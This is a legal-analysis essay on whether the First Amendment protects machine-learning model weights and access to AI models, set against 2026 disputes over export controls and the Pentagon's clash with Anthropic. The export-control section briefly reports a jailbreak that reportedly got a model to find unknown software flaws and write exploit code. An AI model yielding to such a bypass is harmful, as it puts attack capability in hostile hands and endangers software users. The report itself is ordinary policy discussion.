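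Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, answered the joint letter ten days later. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that the encryption cases established only that code can be speech, and that a court must still ask what a particular piece of code does. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly make a machine turn an input into an output, and even a skilled engineer cannot learn what a model does by looking at them. He concludes that the First Amendment covers the research papers and source code behind a model, but generally not its weights.

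Rozenshtein supported this with an example that Orin Kerr had used to criticise *Junger*. Someone who designs a new padlock could explain how it works better by giving another person the lock to take apart than by describing it in writing. By the reasoning in *Junger*, the padlock is then an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. Robbing a bank would likewise be an effective way to teach bank robbery. If an object or act counts as speech because it conveys information about itself, the distinction between speech and conduct disappears.

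The padlock example refutes the simplest argument for protecting weights as speech, that publishing them shows other people how the model works. It is weaker against Paradis's argument, because a padlock conveys information only about padlocks, whereas a language model's weights contain information about language and about much of what people have written.

Rozenshtein's own test is also stricter than the one in *Corley*. He would treat code as speech only if its expressive role outweighs its functional one. The *Corley* judges accepted that DeCSS was speech and considered its function only when deciding how closely to examine the law. Rozenshtein wrote that courts have wisely avoided repeating Patel's remark that object code is speech, while CDT cited *Corley* as holding that object code can be expressive.

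Two months later, the law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended a California bill, SB 1047, in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024). The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to certify that a model could not help cause mass casualties, or else take precautions against misuse. They argued that weights are almost never anyone's expression because no human writes them or can read them. Leading experts had needed months and large amounts of computing power just to begin interpreting a medium-sized model.

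They applied the test for expressive conduct from the flag-burning cases. Patel had refused to apply that test to Snuffle because Bernstein wrote the program in a language. A court would use the test only after deciding that weights are not a language, so the test can't settle whether weights are speech.

Their fallback argument was stronger. They argued that even if weights have some expressive content, a law like SB 1047 restricts them because of what they can do, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*. They compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so no court considered it.

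### Two weights and seven billion

A very small model illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a taxi charges $1 to start and $2 a mile, and a program has to learn these prices from three past trips: one mile cost $3, two miles $5 and three miles $7. The program starts with the formula y = ax + b, where x is the miles and y is the fare, and adjusts a and b until the formula matches the fares, which gives y = 2x + 1. The model's weights are 2 and 1, and anyone who knows the formula can read the taxi's prices from them.

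A language model with 7 billion weights also gets its numbers by adjusting them to fit examples. If each weight takes up two bytes, the file is about 14 gigabytes. A person who read one weight every second without stopping would need about 222 years to finish and would understand almost nothing. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay from the research company Answer.AI, prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012. The essay points out that such numbers cannot do anything on their own. That is true, but it is a weak defence because running the file takes little effort, and Fletcher's point about compiling was weak for the same reason.

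By Rozenshtein's reasoning, the First Amendment should cover the taxi weights but not the 14-gigabyte file, because a person can read the taxi weights like an equation. He admits there is no clear dividing line, but he thinks real models fall well on the unprotected side. The argument that no human writes weights is less useful here, because a program also found the 2 and the 1, yet a statistician who published those numbers in a paper would plainly be speaking. Rozenshtein's case therefore depends much more on whether people can read the weights than on who wrote them.

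Paradis would give the larger model the stronger claim to protection. The taxi weights come from prices, so he would give them only whatever protection scientific data receives. The language model learned from human writing, so he would apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on it. CDT's reasoning also favours the larger model, because only it can generate new text. Rozenshtein considers what a person can learn by looking at the weights, while his opponents consider the training data and the output.

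Rozenshtein calls weights part of the instructions given to a computer, while Paradis calls them data on which instructions operate. Paradis's term fits the taxi model, where "multiply, then add" is the instruction and 2 and 1 are data. But changing the 2 to a 3 changes every fare except the starting charge, so calling the weights data does not make them less functional.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advised lawmakers who want to restrict dangerous models, and distinguished a model's algorithms from its weights. Engineers write training programs in readable languages such as Python, discuss them, and study them in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects these programs. Since nobody discusses billions of weights one by one, Mark and Scher compared weights to object code. They said the Ninth Circuit had declined to protect object code, but Fletcher had expressed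 no opinion on it. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also concluded that sharing weights is conduct, not speech.

This division would protect much less than the encryption rulings did. Anyone with Snuffle's source code could compile it on an ordinary computer, but someone with the training code for a large language model still needs the data and enormous computing power to produce the weights. A government could therefore keep the working model from almost everyone without restricting the code.

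### Data, research and the right to use a model

One argument for open weights is that they are scientific data, which people don't need to be able to read like a text. A seismograph's raw output is also meaningless to most people, but a ban on publishing it would raise a First Amendment problem. In response to this comparison, Rozenshtein argued that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. Nelson made a similar point about encryption code in his dissent, but a year later the Sixth Circuit still treated such code as speech in *Junger*. A court that followed *Junger* would probably want a better reason for excluding weights than their most common use.

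The argument from research is the closest to Cohn's original case, which was about a scientist who wanted colleagues to test his work. The joint letter cited Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that auditors with access to a model's weights can attack it more effectively and interpret it more thoroughly. Kerr's padlock comparison also counts against this argument, since a locksmith learns by taking locks apart too. A government could also give approved researchers the weights while banning general release, an arrangement NTIA described as one form of "structured access". This would only partly answer the research argument, because someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and Patel had objected to officials making such decisions without fixed criteria.

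Users have a separate claim that does not depend on weights being speech. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information and ideas, and CDT argued that this could include what a model generates. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on that right to argue that AI outputs are protected. Rozenshtein partly agreed, writing that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though he does not consider its object code to be speech. But he thought that most people do not need weights, because they use models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through a company's servers.

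That answer works only while a company is willing and able to offer the service. It also does not help people who need to run a model on their own computers, such as a hospital that does not want to send patient records to a developer. Salib and colleagues added that the First Amendment protects tools for expression less strongly than speech itself. The users' claim is therefore much more useful against a rule that cuts off all access to a model than against one that stops only the release of its weights.

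### Cohn on open-weight models

Cohn's own recorded comments on open-weight AI are about cost and access. She discussed it with host Stewart Alsop on April 27, 2026, in the Crazy Wisdom Podcast episode *Privacy Is the New Counterculture*. According to the show's summary, which paraphrases her, she considers open weights fundamentally different from traditional open-source software because training a large model takes so much money. A graduate student could write Snuffle alone and give it away, but only an organisation with a great deal of capital can produce a leading AI model, so the public depends on that organisation's decision to release it.

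One remedy she suggested was compulsory licensing, which already exists for cover songs. Once a songwriter releases a song in the United States, other musicians can record their own versions without permission if they pay a royalty set by law. A similar rule for AI might require developers to let others use their models for a fee. The summary also mentions easements, which give someone a limited right to use another person's land, such as a path across a field.

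These proposals address a problem that the *Bernstein* argument cannot solve, because the First Amendment limits what the government may do and gives nobody a right to weights that a private company keeps secret. Compulsory licensing would use government power to open up models, whereas Bernstein wanted the government not to interfere with his program. Cohn's comparison with songs is consistent with weights being speech, since songs are speech and the law still makes songwriters license them. But the comparison is incomplete, because a cover band works from a song the public can already hear, while a developer with secret weights would have to hand them over or run the model for others. If weights are speech, the developer might object that the government was forcing it to speak.

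The summary includes no view from Cohn on whether weights are speech. Writing about code in general in an essay for the Ars Electronica festival, Cohn (2003) said she believed that treating code as speech would help keep the internet free, but added that *Corley* had shown that courts could accept the principle and still rule against publication. In June 2026, EFF applied the principle to AI models in response to new export controls. It acknowledged that the models "raise new questions", but argued that restricting access to them raised the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption.

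## The restrictions on AI models in 2026 and EFF's response

Four months before those export controls, a federal appeals court made it harder to win a First Amendment case by arguing only that code is speech. One of the plaintiffs, a Texas company called Defense Distributed, publishes computer files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic single-shot pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The company and a gun-rights group sued and argued in the trial court that all computer code is protected expression.

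### The Third Circuit's test

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against them on February 12, 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment covers code only if the particular use that a law burdens involves expressing or communicating ideas. It does not cover purely functional code, and whoever claims the right has to show that the code is something more. A court should consider:

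1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how the writer or user interacts with it;
3. who is communicating, and with whom or what;
4. whether the code's purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
5. what, if anything, the code communicates.

Krause found Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein* illuminating even though the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn it. She stressed the evidence behind it, which showed that cryptographers actually used source code to state hypotheses and check each other's work. In her view, the *Junger* court had asked only whether source code could communicate. She also rejected that court's comparison of code to a musical score. Nobody has a purely functional use for a score, she wrote, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. She repeated Kerr's example of the instructive bank robbery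 and noted that legislatures can ban the distribution of ransomware.

The gun-file publishers also argued that their files were information and that the Supreme Court had described sharing information as speech. Krause thought the files were more like aeronautical charts, which the Ninth Circuit had once likened to a compass, a technical tool that pilots rely on. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Ninth Circuit was discussing whether publishers must pay for harmful errors, which is very different from forbidding them to publish.

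The publishers lost because their complaint lacked detail. They listed file formats without explaining which ones could program a printer, and they included plain text files about federal gun laws, although New Jersey had not banned those files. They said every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The trial judge had invited them to add details, but they declined. Krause therefore never decided whether files for printing a gun are speech.

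In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey chose not to respond until the Court asked it to. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), lists the state's answer on November 25 and no decision yet.

### What a publisher of weights would have to show

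Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of winning First Amendment protection for their code. That is true for companies that can prove their code is expressive. A publisher of model weights would need evidence of how people use the file, similar to Abelson's sworn statement for Bernstein about how scientists use programs. Researchers could testify that they exchange weights to repeat each other's experiments or to test theories about how a model works internally. The publisher would also have to specify which files the rule restricts, because training code and a research paper raise different questions from the weights.

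A university group that releases a small model with a paper, so that others can check its results, would have the best chance of First Amendment protection. A company that releases a chatbot for millions of people to run would have more difficulty. Most of those people would use the weights only to operate a computer, and Krause noted that the *Corley* court had called a programmer's communication with a computer "never protected". But a ban on publication would stop both the researchers and the ordinary users, and Krause did not explain how a court should treat a rule that burdens both expressive and functional uses.

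Her test is stricter than the one in *Corley*, since a court can reject a claim because of the code's function before examining the law. It is looser than Rozenshtein's, since code that mixes expression and function can qualify even if it is mostly functional.

### Claude's safeguards and the Pentagon

EFF's main First Amendment filings on AI in 2026 concerned a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic did not let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon demanded permission for any use it considered lawful. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on February 27 that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in San Francisco.

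EFF joined a brief in March and another on June 17. In the June brief, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups argued that Claude's design is expression. Anthropic's staff choose what Claude learns from, train it to judge its own answers against written principles, which the company calls a constitution, and reinforce those principles with rules for customers. The groups reasoned that these choices express the company's values, so an order to remove the safeguards would compel speech and should face strict scrutiny. They relied on *Moody*, the social media case, and compared the Pentagon's demand to forcing a newspaper to print an article.

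They did not cite *Bernstein*, *Junger* or *Corley*. Those cases involved people who wanted to publish code, whereas Anthropic needed a right to keep its product unchanged.

The argument works better for Claude's written answers than for the uses in dispute. In one of the brief's examples, Claude reads intelligence reports, picks targets and launches missiles with no human involved. Anthropic is free to state its moral objection to supplying such a system, but a program that launches a missile is mainly performing a function. A court applying Krause's test would ask what the program communicates.

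The argument would also apply well beyond the Pentagon. If a developer's safeguards are its speech, a law that requires safeguards is open to the same objection as an order to remove them. The brief quoted the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote that making companies train their models on particular principles could count as compelled speech. If a court agreed, many AI safety laws would be in doubt.

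The brief's other claim is retaliation, which does not depend on whether code is speech. Officials may not punish a company for protected speech, and a public statement about surveillance and weapons by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is plainly speech. The officials' own words provided evidence of retaliation. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in an official memorandum justifying the designation, officials complained that Anthropic had taken the dispute public.

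Anthropic won its retaliation claim in California. In late March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the supply chain risk designation. EFF (2026) quoted her conclusion that punishing the company for bringing public scrutiny to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that in August the court found the designation unconstitutional.

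The Pentagon had issued a parallel designation under a different law, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld two to one on September 25. According to the same law firm, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Bernstein's case raised no such concern, because he would have had no control over Snuffle once somebody downloaded it. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

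### The export order of June 12

In a separate action on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It told the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone.

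The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher had found one in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. The jailbreak reportedly let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic said the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

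Commerce gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell an individual company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce used that regulation to restrict every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that Commerce also did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

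It was also doubtful whether Anthropic had exported anything. The rules still treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, as they did when Bernstein worried about foreign students in his classroom. But someone who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, without seeing the source code or weights. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the department lacked that power.

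Commerce would most likely respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, giving access to it looks more like giving away the technology. Harvard Law Review found this unconvincing because engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from the definition of an export to a foreigner inside the country.

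On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic's with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and called Fable and its answers "informational materials". In 1997 Bernstein's lawyers lost an argument based on the same phrase, which comes from the emergency powers law. Commerce did not cite that law this time, so the phrase may help Legion even less.

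Three days later Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick's letter did not change the restriction on Fable 5. That restriction had ended in practice by November at the latest, since Anthropic put a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on general release that month.

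### The national-security case

The government had better reasons for concern than in the 1990s, when it never claimed that Snuffle itself posed an immediate danger. In June 2026 it could point to the model's ability to break into computer systems and a specific way round its safeguards. Mayer Brown, which criticised the order's reach, accepted that the finding of a risk from foreign intelligence services had "a factual basis in public record". Reddie explained that older controls might miss this risk because the weights never leave the United States, but people abroad can still use the model's capabilities by sending it prompts.

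This supports some control over access, but not necessarily the one Commerce chose. Defenders of computer systems lost access to the models along with attackers. Krikorian made that objection in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* as chief technology officer of Mozilla, whose browser is the kind of software attackers search for flaws. Graylin and Rosenwasser argued that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading and that the country would do better to regulate it at home. Their objection matters less if a delay of some months gives defenders time to repair their systems, but defenders can use that time best if they have the model.

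### EFF's reply

EFF responded on June 18 with *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, which carries the names of its lawyers Noble and McSherry (2026) but not Cohn's. They mistakenly described the Commerce letter as an executive order. Most of their case was about fairness and policy. They objected that Commerce had singled out a company the administration was already fighting, while other developers with similar models faced only a voluntary scheme for submitting models for government testing 30 days before release.

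EFF made its constitutional argument under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech". It recalled its campaign against encryption controls and argued that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as large language models. It called export controls especially suspect when officials impose them on their own "without clear and fair standards". Patel and Fletcher had objected to the encryption rules for lacking such standards. EFF did not explain why a right to publish software would include a right to use software that its owner has not published.

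Noble and McSherry also conceded that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", whereas EFF had advised Congress in 2023 that open-source AI carried no inherent danger. They wanted rules to be rational, even-handed and no more burdensome than necessary. These are sensible policy aims, but as legal tests they differ greatly in strictness. Nearly every law passes a test of mere rationality, while requiring a rule to be no more burdensome than necessary is stricter than intermediate scrutiny.

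EFF's complaint about unequal treatment also has a limit. EFF argued that Mythos was at most a modest improvement and that competitors were catching up, but a government could respond by restricting the competitors as well. Something like this happened within days, when OpenAI limited the June 26 launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and describes government approval as having become the practice for advanced models. Treating companies alike removed one of EFF's objections, but the public still had to wait for the government's permission.

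### Publishing a program and selling access to one

Bernstein wanted other cryptographers to read and criticise Snuffle, whereas Anthropic kept its model's weights secret and sold the model's answers. Judge Fletcher called source code expressive mainly because scientists use it to share ideas with each other. That reason does not apply here, because the Commerce Department did not stop Anthropic from publishing anything that other researchers could study.

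The two cases are more alike in how the rules affected Americans. Both rules were aimed at foreigners, but Bernstein could not post to an internet discussion group without foreigners reading it, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access as well. The government could reply that Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone and could eventually have checked its customers' nationality, while Bernstein had no way to check his readers'.

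Anthropic's customers have a better free-speech argument than the comparison with Snuffle. They could claim the right to receive information and ideas, and that claim is strongest against a rule that cuts off a model completely, as the June order did in practice. But they could still use other models, including earlier ones from Anthropic, so a court might compare the order to closing one library in a city that has several.

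Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, has argued that advocates must move beyond "code is speech". The disputes of 2026 give that view considerable support. Anthropic won in California because officials had punished it for speaking, and Legion's first argument was that Commerce lacked the power to control access at all. Neither needed a court to find that software is expression. The older principle is still useful to someone who wants to publish code or weights, because a retaliation claim would not help a researcher whom officials denied permission without retaliating.

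### The June order, the MONITOR Act and the Ninth Circuit's three faults

Fletcher had faulted the encryption rules because they made scientists get permission to publish, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. The June order was at least as bad on discretion, because Commerce wrote to one company and did not publish criteria that others could follow. When Lutnick restored access for some partners, he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", which does not specify what safeguards an excluded customer would need. Krikorian complained of a "total lack of rules" for switching off a model.

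The procedure was no better, because Commerce sent the letter in secret and without warning, and did not have to justify the order to a judge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue, as Cohn's team did in 1995, that the government has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Under *Freedman*, the film-licensing case, the government would have had to go to court itself and prove its case quickly.

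Those complaints matter under the First Amendment only if the order restricted expression, and the comparison with *Bernstein* is weakest on this point. A court might find expression in Claude's answers or in the design choices that FIRE and EFF described, but probably not in the sale of access itself. If the order didn't restrict expression, its lack of standards and deadlines would be an administrative failing that Legion could challenge only on other grounds.

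On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The bill is one of three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none is law yet.

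The bill would remove the objection that Commerce was stretching export law to cover something new, and a general rule would be harder to use against one disfavoured company. But the bill could be more vulnerable than the June order to the first fault Fletcher identified. A requirement for approval before release can apply to a developer who wants to publish weights for anyone to download and study, and that developer's position is much closer to Bernstein's than Anthropic's is. If a court accepted that such a release was expression, the regulator would need definite criteria for refusal, a short deadline and a duty to defend each refusal promptly before a judge.

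Those conditions could be hard to meet. Testers may need months to learn what a new model can do, and a deadline short enough to satisfy *Freedman* might expire before they finish. Congress could avoid part of the problem by defining the dangerous capabilities in the law, banning the release of models that have them and letting the government ask a judge to stop a particular release. That would resemble the ban on tools for breaking copy protection that the court upheld in *Corley*. But a judge can act only if the government learns of the danger in time, and nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. Schiff's requirement for approval before release avoids that risk.
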